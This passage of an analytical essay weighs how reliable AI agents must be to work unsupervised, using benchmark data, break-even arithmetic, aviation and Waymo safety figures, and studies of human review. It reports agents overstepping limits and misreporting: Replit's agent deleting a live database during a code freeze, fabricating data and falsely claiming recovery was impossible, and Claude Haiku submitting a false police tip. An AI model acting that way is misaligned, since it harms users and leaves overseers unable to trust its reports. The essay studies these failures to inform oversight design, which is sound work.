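| October | 46% | 35% | 2 h 13 min | 16 minutes |

On the October curve, agents succeed three quarters of the time at tasks of about 25 minutes. The 50% horizon doubled roughly every five months, but the 80% horizon grew by only about 30% in seven months. This fits Naam's claim that OpenAI's 80% horizon is growing much more slowly than in the forecasts.

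These numbers are rough because both 80% horizons are far shorter than any task in the two groups. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes instead of 16. Estimating how quickly the 80% horizon is growing also requires data on shorter tasks.

### What the critics say

Naam's post responds to three objections. One is that the index may not be the ideal way to estimate a horizon. The concern is reasonable, especially for an estimate of 26.7 hours, since METR considered its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable. But some of the gap remains without the index. In August 2025, METR first measured GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes, about twice the 12 minutes implied for OpenAI's internal work more than a year later, when its staff had better models.

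Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, so that data from OpenAI and Google understate what the best agents can do. In Naam's figures, comparing OpenAI's work with the best models gives a ratio of 133, and comparing it with OpenAI's own models gives 33. Another company's lead could help explain the difference between those two ratios, but not the remaining factor of 33.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Anthropic figures reported by The Rundown AI. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while people supervise, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself. The 26% therefore can't be converted into an unaided success rate or used to establish whether measured success rates hold in real work.

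Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes METR's assessment that progress at Anthropic has sped up as evidence that the company has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Naam objects that Anthropic had the most compelling evidence removed from METR's report. Google found no significant acceleration, and the two companies may really differ. But a company can speed up its research with agents that often fail, so neither finding shows how often agents succeed.

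The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Benchmark designers try to include only tasks that can be done, but a researcher may ask for a fix to an unfixable problem, or for an experiment that needs data nobody has. If a tenth of delegated tasks are impossible, OpenAI's October rates imply an 80% horizon of 26 minutes on the rest, instead of 16. If a fifth are impossible, the horizon is 44 minutes, and the 33-fold gap shrinks to about 12-fold.

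An operator can't exclude impossible tasks from the calculation, though, because they are part of the job. It matters whether the agent reports that it couldn't do the task or hands over work that looks finished. OpenAI's success rates count both outcomes as failures, but only the second is a silent error.

### Missing context and messy instructions

A larger part of the gap may come from whose time was measured. METR's times come from newcomers to a project. In Kwa and colleagues' comparison, newcomers took five to 18 times as long as the regular staff, who know the code and don't have to find out where things are or why a strange-looking setting exists.

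If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who knows the project, they would be much shorter than METR's for the same task. A task that takes that researcher 12 minutes might take a newcomer one to three and a half hours. Measured in newcomers' time, the 33-fold gap between the horizons would shrink to between twofold and sevenfold, and impossible tasks could account for much of the rest.

This explanation is speculative, because it depends on whose speed OpenAI's estimates assume, and METR's comparison covered only a few of its own jobs. It also wouldn't explain a gap that keeps growing, since a change of units changes every year's figures by the same factor. But it could explain much of the factor of 33 even if METR's measurements are right. For a company deciding whether to delegate a job, the relevant length is the time its own staff would take, so the shorter internal horizons are the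 better guide.

Missing context also affects the agent directly. A benchmark has to give the agent everything it needs, because its designers want to test whether the agent can do the task. In real work, a colleague may ask for "the usual plots" and assume the agent knows which ones those are. The agent can search old files, ask, or guess, and a wrong guess can produce competent work that nobody can use.

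Informal wording lowers success rates less, at least when the question still contains the necessary information. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded only about an eighth less often when Rabanser and colleagues worded questions casually.

### Passing the tests and being accepted

Stricter grading can affect success rates more than informal wording does. METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) compared automatic tests with a full review of the same work. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready to add to the projects without further changes. Common faults included too few tests, missing documentation and poor formatting. METR estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes to make a typical passing solution acceptable.

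In another METR study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of three projects reviewed agents' fixes for real bugs. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected the original human fixes. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the agents tested, because they couldn't revise their fixes in response to a reviewer's comments, as human programmers normally do.

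These losses could compound. Suppose an agent scores 75% on a benchmark with careful prompts and automatic tests. If casual wording reduces its success rate by the same proportion as it did for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the rate drops to about 66%. If reviewers then reject half of the work that passes the tests, it drops to 33%, without accounting for missing context. The two losses may overlap, and neither was measured on the agent's actual job, so the example shows only that an agent scoring 75% could produce usable work much less often.

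Some errors are found only after publication, when more people read the work. On October 6, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. The company also revised 14 others that day. The release included machine-checkable versions of many of the proofs, which help protect against such mistakes, but a person has to notice the errors in informal manuscripts.

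### Whole jobs from the workplace

Agents' Last Exam is one of two benchmarks that test agents on complete pieces of professional work from many occupations. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built it from 1,490 assignments supplied by more than 250 professionals in 55 industries. The assignments include legal filings, financial models and the design of manufactured parts, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026). They would normally take a person from hours to weeks.

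The best system, Codex with GPT-5.5, completed 26.2% of the assignments. On the hardest assignments, which require an agent to keep track of many steps and get every part right, it completed 8.6%, and the average across all systems was 2.6%. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 completed none of the hardest assignments. Spending more didn't reliably help, since one attempt to use far more computing power cost $630 and succeeded only 2.9% of the time.

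An agent gets no partial credit on this benchmark, so one missing or faulty item means failure. If a deliverable has ten requirements and an agent meets each one 87.5% of the time, independently, it will meet all ten only 26% of the time. With partial credit, the same work would average 87.5%. That score may be more useful to someone who will finish the job anyway, but anyone who sends the result straight to a client needs to know how often the agent meets every requirement.

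The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests whether AI agents' work meets a client's standard. Its projects come from freelance platforms such as Upwork and include video editing, architecture, data analysis and jewellery design. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, explains that evaluators compare an agent's work with a human professional's and decide whether a client would pay for it, so an attractive window design fails if its dimensions are wrong.

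When the index launched in late 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to this standard. By mid-2026 the best score was 4.17%, from Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's CoWork application. METR had estimated the same model's 50% horizon at 12 hours. Grading explains some of this contrast. The type of work also contributes, because METR's tasks are mostly in software and don't require an agent to edit a video or draw a building.

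Dunham writes that the score has "barely moved", which is true in percentage points. But the best result rose from six of the index's 240 projects to ten, an increase of two thirds in about half a year. If that rate continued, the score would double roughly every eight months. Four extra projects are too few to establish a trend, so progress could be slow or at the start of a steep rise. Both benchmarks' scores also predate OpenAI's GPT-6 models, so they are better evidence of how much a strict standard lowers a success rate than of what the best agents can do now.

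## What success rate makes autonomy acceptable?

The success rate an agent needs depends on what its errors cost. A 4% success rate is poor for an agent that delivers finished work to clients, but it would be excellent for one that proposes molecules for a cheap laboratory test, where a single success can pay for thousands of failures. Even 99% is too low for a job in which one mistake can ruin a company.

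### The break-even success rate

Suppose a success is worth V and an uncaught error costs L, both compared with not doing the task at all. An agent with success rate *p* gains pV per task on average and loses (1 − p)L, so letting it act alone pays when

pV > (1 − p)L.

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)V gives L/V < p/(1 − p). At a success rate of 75%, the loss from an error must therefore be less than three times the value of a success, the same ratio as in Kalai and colleagues' penalty for wrong answers. Solving for *p* gives a break-even success rate of L/(V + L). If the loss from an error is a hundred times the value of a success, the agent must succeed more than 100/101 of the time, or about 99.01%.

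The table applies the formula to three jobs, each under two arrangements. The dollar amounts are invented.

| Job | Value of a success | Cost of an uncaught error | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting ideas that take minutes to dismiss | $500 | $5 | 1% |
| Suggesting ideas that take a week to dismiss | $500 | $2,500 | 83% |
| Handling any customer refund | $6 | $40 | 87% |
| Handling small refunds only | $6 | $15 | 71% |
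| Changing a database that has no backup | $100 | $100,000 | 99.9% |
| Changing a database that has a tested backup | $100 | $300 | 75% |

An agent that suggests ideas, such as possible causes of a software fault, can be useful even if it is wrong nearly every time, as long as someone can dismiss a bad suggestion in minutes. A 75% success rate is not enough if the team spends a week on each bad suggestion before dropping it.

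For refunds, the company saves $6 of staff time on each request the agent handles correctly and loses $40 on each mistake. At a 75% success rate, it gains $450 and loses $1,000 on every 100 requests. If it restricts the agent to small purchases, its losses fall to $375 and it gains $75 overall.

In the database example, the agent needs a much lower success rate if its mistakes can be reversed. It needs 99.9% if a wrong change destroys the records for good, but breaks even at 75% if an engineer can restore them for $300. An engineer might set up a backup in an afternoon, while getting an agent from 75% to 99.9% on the same task would take about three years of rapid progress, by METR's curve.

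But a backup helps only if someone notices the error in time. A silent error that alters a few prices can spread into every later backup, and by the time a customer complains, the company may have no clean copy left.

### When the average hides a disaster

L is an average over all uncaught errors, which is misleading if most are trivial and a few are ruinous. Suppose an agent saves $100 on each database change, but one change in 10,000 destroys data worth $500,000. The average loss is $50 per change, so the agent earns its owner $50 per change on average, but there is a 63% chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 changes. A large company with hundreds of separate databases could absorb the loss, but a small one might go bankrupt and never collect the savings from later changes.

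Testing is also unlikely to reveal the risk. This agent has a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 test changes without a disaster, and its operator would then estimate the average loss at zero.

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that this happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Dhaka Stream reports that the database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

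Lemkin also says the agent fabricated reports and user data and told him that recovery was impossible (SFist, 2025). Replit did recover the data. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes.

The backup greatly limited the damage, but a user who believed the agent's false message might have started rebuilding the database by hand. An operator therefore needs to know in advance which actions can be reversed, without relying on the agent that made the mistake.

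Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was unacceptable and "should never be possible". By that standard, the operator has to prevent the worst failure, however much time the agent saves on a typical day, for example by withholding permission to delete live data. A written instruction to leave the data alone didn't prevent the deletion.

### A fixed limit on the worst failures

The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for large aircraft, *AC 25.1309-1B*, bases the allowed frequency of a failure on how severe its effects are.

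| Severity | Typical effect | Highest frequency, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the last figure comes from. Faults in aircraft systems were causing about four accidents per 10 million flight hours, and the target was to get below one. If a large aircraft has 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that target rate, or one per billion hours. So even this absolute limit was based on the existing accident record, and assuming a different number of possible failures would have changed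 it.

Industry has a similar scheme in the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508, which defines four safety integrity levels for electronic safety systems, such as those in chemical plants. If a system has to act only occasionally, as an emergency shut-off does, the lowest level requires it to work more than 90% of the time and the highest more than 99.99%. A system that works 75% of the time doesn't meet even the lowest level.

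Because nobody can test an aircraft part for billions of hours, manufacturers combine parts that fail independently. If each of two systems fails once in about 32,000 flight hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. The FAA also requires designers to assume that any single part will fail, however unlikely that is, and to make sure that its failure alone can't be catastrophic.

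The same rule would be useful for agents, but a second language model might not satisfy it. The FAA counts several failures as one if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent, and different models often make the same mistakes. A database permission or a spending limit is a better second barrier because it doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

The FAA doesn't accept a calculated probability as sufficient evidence either. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, it recommends that manufacturers write detailed requirements and verify that the design meets them. This would be hard for a language model, whose behaviour comes from training instead of a written specification. It is easier for the conventional software around the model, which controls what the agent can do.

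### Doing better than the person replaced

A fixed limit can keep out a system that is safer than what people use now. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in the group's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

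The break-even formula can include this comparison. Let V now be the value of a good result before labour costs, let *q* be the person's success rate, and let *c* be how much more the person costs per task than the agent. The agent is the better choice when

p > q − c/(V + L).

If a person is right 95% of the time and costs $6 more per task than the agent, and a good result is worth $100 more than a bad one, the agent needs a success rate of only 89% to break even. If the difference is $10,000, it needs 94.9%, so the $6 saving hardly matters.

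Waymo's driverless taxis are the best test of this standard, though they aren't language-model agents. Waymo reports that they drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. That is 82% fewer than its benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They also had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, or about three where human drivers would have had 58.

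Part of the difference comes from adjusting for crashes that people don't report to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are missing from the human data. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

An independent study supports the main result. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers'. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for humans.

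Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the low figure for San Francisco may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. It also calls the human standard "way too low" in its headline, a reasonable objection because the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo has partly answered this by publishing an insurance study in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Those vehicles have better safety equipment than average, but the comparison still includes impaired drivers.

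### Why California took Waymo off the freeways

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that three of the cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 on November 5. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo says nobody was hurt on Route 101 and there were no collisions. The company then suspended driverless freeway rides across the country but kept operating on city streets.

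The ban is compatible with Waymo's safety claims, although Sataua (2026) contrasts the two in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, so the 82% reduction doesn't establish how safe the cars are there. The crash count also leaves out cases where a car enters a work zone without hitting anyone, even though a worker could be in its path the next time.

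In a July statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, Adkins argued that regulators should judge the technology on millions of miles of data, not on one viral video. A clip of the Interstate 280 incident did go viral, but the department also had evidence of a pattern. Waymo had reported more than a dozen similar incursions to federal regulators in June, and its fixes hadn't stopped them.

The cars kept failing in the same kind of situation, like the fixed agent that fails the same 25 tasks every time. Because the cars run the same software, a weakness can affect many of them at once, whereas a human driver's bad habit mostly affects only that driver's car. The department could ban the cars only from the roads where the failures occurred. An agent that beats humans on average can also be worse than them at one part of the job, so an operator should compare the two on each type of task.

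### Agents compared with METR's human testers

METR recorded how often people failed its tasks, so the same comparison is possible for language-model agents. A 2026 reanalysis of its data found the longest tasks on which an agent was at least as reliable as METR's human testers. For GPT-5, these were about 4.5 hours long, although its 50% horizon at the time was 2.3 hours. GPT-5 could match the humans while failing most of the longer tasks because the humans failed most of them too.

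This human-relative horizon doubled about every 1.9 months, compared with seven months for the 50% horizon over the same period. For Claude Opus 4.5, it reached 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The analysis includes a warning against taking that figure literally.

METR's formula for the odds of success, (h/t)^β, explains how such a number can arise. If the humans' values of *h* and β are H and b, the two curves cross at

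log t = (β log h − b log H) / (β − b).

When the agent's success rate falls only slightly faster with task length than the humans', β is close to *b*. The denominator is then nearly zero, so a small change in either curve moves the crossing far.

The result also depends on how poorly the human testers did. Their fitted success rate on METR's longest tasks was only 22%, and they had limited incentives to succeed. METR says they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. If better-motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon would drop from 444 billion minutes to 36 minutes.

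The comparison therefore can't show that agents are as reliable as professionals on long tasks, but it supports the claim that a fixed requirement of 80% or 99% success can be higher than the rate people achieve. A company that wants to replace a particular employee should find out how often that employee gets the job right, which few companies measure.

### Whether the agent is worth the money

By an economic standard, autonomy is acceptable as long as the agent leaves its operator better off. METR defends a version of this standard when it cautions that a 50% horizon of several hours doesn't mean people can delegate every shorter task. Tasks where reliability is critical and results are hard to verify need a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile. By the break-even formula, a 98% threshold corresponds to an error that loses the operator 49 times what a success gains.

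When the error rate falls, losses from errors may fall by less. METR expects that an agent needing half as many human interventions would probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention would take more work. If the error rate halves but the average loss per error doubles, the operator's expected loss, (1 − p)L, stays the same.

A job's price doesn't reliably predict whether a model will fail at it either. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between what a task paid and how often a model succeeded. An operator who gives an agent only low-paying jobs limits the cost of errors but shouldn't expect a lower error rate.

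The economic standard works well when the operator bears all the losses. But a company that saves money with an error-prone agent may be passing the losses on to its customers, who never agreed to the risk. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake only because a customer took it to a tribunal. Where errors can injure strangers, a regulator has good reason to impose a fixed limit, even if the agent makes the operator money.

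### How many trials it takes

An operator also needs evidence that the agent meets the chosen standard. If an agent fails with probability *f* on each independent trial, it gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − f)^n. To rule out a failure rate of *f* or more at 95% confidence, the operator needs enough trials to make this probability at most 5%. Taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − f),

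which is close to 3/f when *f* is small.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 25% | 11 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Eleven successes in a row are enough to conclude that an agent does better than 75%. Showing that it fails less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if there is one failure. Testing against aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

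An agent that meets the standard can easily fail such a test. One with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. An agent needs a much lower failure rate to have a good chance of passing. At 0.01%, it passes 74% of the time.

The trials must also resemble the real work. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, which is close to the 299 in the table. Running ten tasks 30 times each wouldn't replace them, because the ten might not include the kind of task the agent fails.

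Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever the software changes. Waymo pools its miles across many software versions because each version would have too few crashes to analyse, and it relies on separate safety checks before each release. Similarly, an operator who switches to a new model every few months may replace an agent long before it has completed 3,000 trials.

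## Can human review make up the difference?

An operator who can't run 3,000 trials, or whose agent would fail them, can still have a person check the agent's work before anyone uses it. The agent no longer works on its own, but it may save a lot of time. How well this works depends on how long a check takes and how many errors the reviewers catch.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a job takes a person 60 minutes by hand and an agent gets it right 75% of the time. A reviewer spends 10 minutes on each result and redoes the failures from scratch. The average job then takes

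10 + 0.25 × 60 = 25 minutes

of human time instead of 60. The agent spares someone an hour on three quarters of the jobs, or 45 minutes on average, so review pays as long as it takes less than 45 minutes.

If reviewers catch only 80% of the errors, 5% of finished work is still wrong. The average time falls to 22 minutes because nobody redoes the work with missed errors. A manager who tracks only time would therefore think careless reviewers were more efficient than careful ones.

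We can include the harm from missed errors by counting it in minutes of somebody's time, assuming that people make no mistakes when they work by hand. At a catch rate of 80%, review takes the least total time if the harm from a missed error is between 110 and 760 minutes. Below that range, letting the agent work unchecked takes less, and above it, doing the job by hand does. At a catch rate of 50%, the range shrinks to between 140 and 340 minutes. At 22%, which is 10 minutes divided by 45, the range disappears and review is never the best choice.

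### How many errors people catch

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on a very quick kind of review, in which a coding agent asks permission before it acts. Partway through each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused six commands that the checker would have allowed, so adding human review to the checker would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

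These testers had less to lose than most programmers, because they weren't working on their own code. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making the automatic checker the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. And a glance at a permission request is very different from a ten-minute review of finished work.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes wrote code that visibly failed, and sometimes introduced a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when they were highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

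A recent failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. When a silent defect came right after a visible failure, 12 of 24 participants resolved it. When a correct task came between the two, 1 of 11 did. The groups are small, but the result matches what regular AI users told the researchers in earlier interviews. One said of a system that was doing well, "I think, Okay, I can offload this."

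Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output and discount evidence against it, and it can affect even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Overall, the suggestions were wrong about as often as an agent with a 75% success rate would be, though they did not come from a language model.

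*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians answered medical questions without help and then with a real language model's advice. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Developers often add citations to make answers easier to check, but the advice was much more persuasive when it cited a source that seemed to support it. Physicians then adopted correct advice 77% of the time instead of 34%, and resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time instead of 92%.

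Reviewers also correct an AI's mistakes less often when correcting them takes extra effort, according to a randomised experiment with 2,784 people cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In the 60-minute job above, a reviewer who finds an error has to spend another hour redoing the work. Having somebody else redo it may help.

### Rare errors are harder to catch

As an agent improves, its reviewers see fewer mistakes and have less reason to look for them. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises the well-documented finding that people watching for a signal are more likely to miss it as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

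The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*. As Dissanayake and colleagues summarise it, automating routine work makes people supervisors and deprives them of the practice they need to step in when the machine fails. One of their interviewees, who generates all code with AI, complained of "getting rusty".

If reviewers become less vigilant as an agent improves, much of the benefit can be lost. Suppose an agent succeeds 75% of the time and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, so 5% of the finished work is wrong. If the success rate rises to 95% and reviewers still catch 80% of errors, that share falls to 1%. If they catch only 40%, it falls to 3%, and if they catch none, it stays at 5%.

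Telling reviewers the true error rate may help. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this by having an AI model review drafted briefs, 30% of which contained a planted error. When the prompt gave the true rate, the reviewer looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figures reached the client. When the prompt gave a rate of 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. This saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost an average of 135 minutes per draft to errors, assuming each error takes up 600 minutes. People may respond differently from a model whose prompt states how much time is at stake, but an operator can easily tell reviewers the true error rate.

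### Where review has worked

Reviewers did much better in a randomised trial of an AI system for lung pathology. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the system's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. Only 12 observations met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. The pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other 108 errors, since they might have got some of those cases wrong without the AI as well. Overall, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about two and a half times as high with the AI as without it.

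In another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), automation bias occurred about 7% of the time. Time pressure didn't make it more frequent, although there were too few cases to be sure. It did seem to make the resulting errors worse.

Legal reviewers have had similar success. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a court can issue a default judgment if the plaintiff's claim meets certain requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that people who checked these requirements with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes. On most requirements, they did better than the assistant alone or people without it. They accepted some wrong recommendations, but the gains from the right ones outweighed the losses.

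It isn't obvious why Dratsch's radiologists did so much worse than the pathologists, since both groups could see the images. Dratsch's team had deliberately built up the radiologists' trust before the errors began, and asked them for ratings on a scale with several neighbouring categories, which can make a wrong suggestion look plausible. Catch rates evidently depend on the task, so an operator should measure them by planting known errors in the work under review.

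### Approving each action

Reviewers can step in before the work is finished. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026), a Microsoft study, found that programmers who use agents also set limits in advance, plan the work with the agent and watch it as it runs. When the agent's code was hard to review, some programmers treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct.

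The most demanding form of review is approving every action, which Claude Code long required by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. Users accepted 93% of the requests when Anthropic wrote that post, and 97% by August 2026. The experiment with dangerous commands suggests that many people weren't reading the commands they approved, although a high approval rate alone could mean that nearly all of them were safe.

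By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have either used a mode that skips approval requests or turned off requests for shell commands. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, Anthropic's study of millions of interactions, reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced approving each step with watching the agent and stepping in, which may be a better use of their attention.

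People who watch an agent work can also miss things. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent on websites with manipulative designs avoided the traps more often in 14 of 16 tasks, often by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected. But they focused on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page.

Anthropic made the automatic checker the default for most individual and team plans in August. It blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems, and it returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the checker. People may choose manual approval for riskier work, so the comparison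 isn't a fair test. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Approving only what can't be undone

If only two of an agent's 100 actions are irreversible, a person who would have spent ten seconds reviewing each action can review only those two and spend more than eight minutes on each. Requests for review are then also unusual enough to attract attention.

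Irreversible actions are hard to recognise. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate copies of a project's code), and it tried to delete branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only local copies. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. Both agents misunderstood what they were about to do, so fixed rules or a separate checker should determine when an agent asks for approval.

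Submitting a form to a stranger is also hard to undo. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates that notice to October 7, 81 days after the submission.

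The damage was small because the website had marked the tip as spam and nobody had forwarded it to the police. Otherwise, detectives could have spent weeks on a false lead before anyone warned them. An agent that repeated the mistake every day would have sent 81 false tips before the first warning. Requiring a person to approve every form before the agent submitted it would have given someone a chance to stop the first false tip.

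### Checkpoints and samples

A checkpoint is a pause at the end of a stage, when a person reviews the work so far. Suppose the 60-minute job has four equal stages, errors are equally likely in each, and a reviewer who catches every error spends 2.5 minutes on each stage. Review still takes 10 minutes in total, but an error now means redoing 15 minutes of work instead of 60, so the average job takes about 14 minutes of human time, down from 25.

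Human review may be most useful before the agent has done anything. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of its requests to act. A rejected plan isn't always wrong, but people are clearly reading the plans. Evidence that the fatal error in a failed run typically comes in the first fifth of the run also supports checking early.

Many agent systems already pause often for human review. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed agent systems, of which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their work.

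Checking only a sample of finished jobs takes much less time but fixes few errors. If reviewers check one job in ten and catch 80% of the errors they see, review time averages about two minutes across all jobs, and 23% of all work is still wrong. The main benefit is an up-to-date estimate of the error rate. Sampling also eventually reveals a recurring fault, but the fault will have occurred an average of 12.5 times by the time a reviewer first catches it, or 125 times if reviewers check one job in 100. Sampling therefore suits work where errors do little harm and someone can still correct them later.

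### Sending doubtful cases to a person

An agent can also hand over the tasks it is least sure about to people. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to test agents before companies deploy them, argues that an agent's success rate when working alone matters less than whether the operator can identify the wrong answers and how much it costs to have people review them. In its tests, two systems working alone differed in accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, but to reach the same target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

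The table compares the arrangements for the 60-minute job. It assumes that reviewers catch 80% of errors, people make no mistakes when they do a job themselves, and they do escalated jobs from scratch. The first and second escalation rows use the agents from the earlier example of withholding doubtful answers, with discrimination of 0.89 and 0.52.

| Arrangement | Human time per job | Finished work still wrong |
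|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 min | 25% |
| Review one job in ten | 2 min | 23% |
| Review every job | 22 min | 5% |
| Escalate 30% of jobs, good discrimination | 18 min | 3% |
| Escalate 31% of jobs, poor discrimination | 19 min | 16.5% |
| Escalate 30%, good discrimination, and review the rest | 26 min | 0.6% |

Escalation takes less time than reviewing everything and leaves fewer errors if discrimination is good. If discrimination is poor, it takes almost as long as full review and leaves more than three times as many errors. The last row is probably too optimistic, because only about 4% of the jobs left to review would contain an error, and people are bad at catching rare errors.

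What the reviewer sees also matters. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants answered questions on which a model had low confidence, and some of them saw its two most likely answers. Those who did adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Seeing the suggestions significantly raised accuracy only on the questions the model got right. Operators may get better results by handing over doubtful cases without the agent's answer, even though the reviewer then has to work without a starting point.

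Withholding advice can cause other mistakes. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that clinicians suffered less from automation bias when an AI gave no advice on cases it was unsure about, but also missed more conditions.

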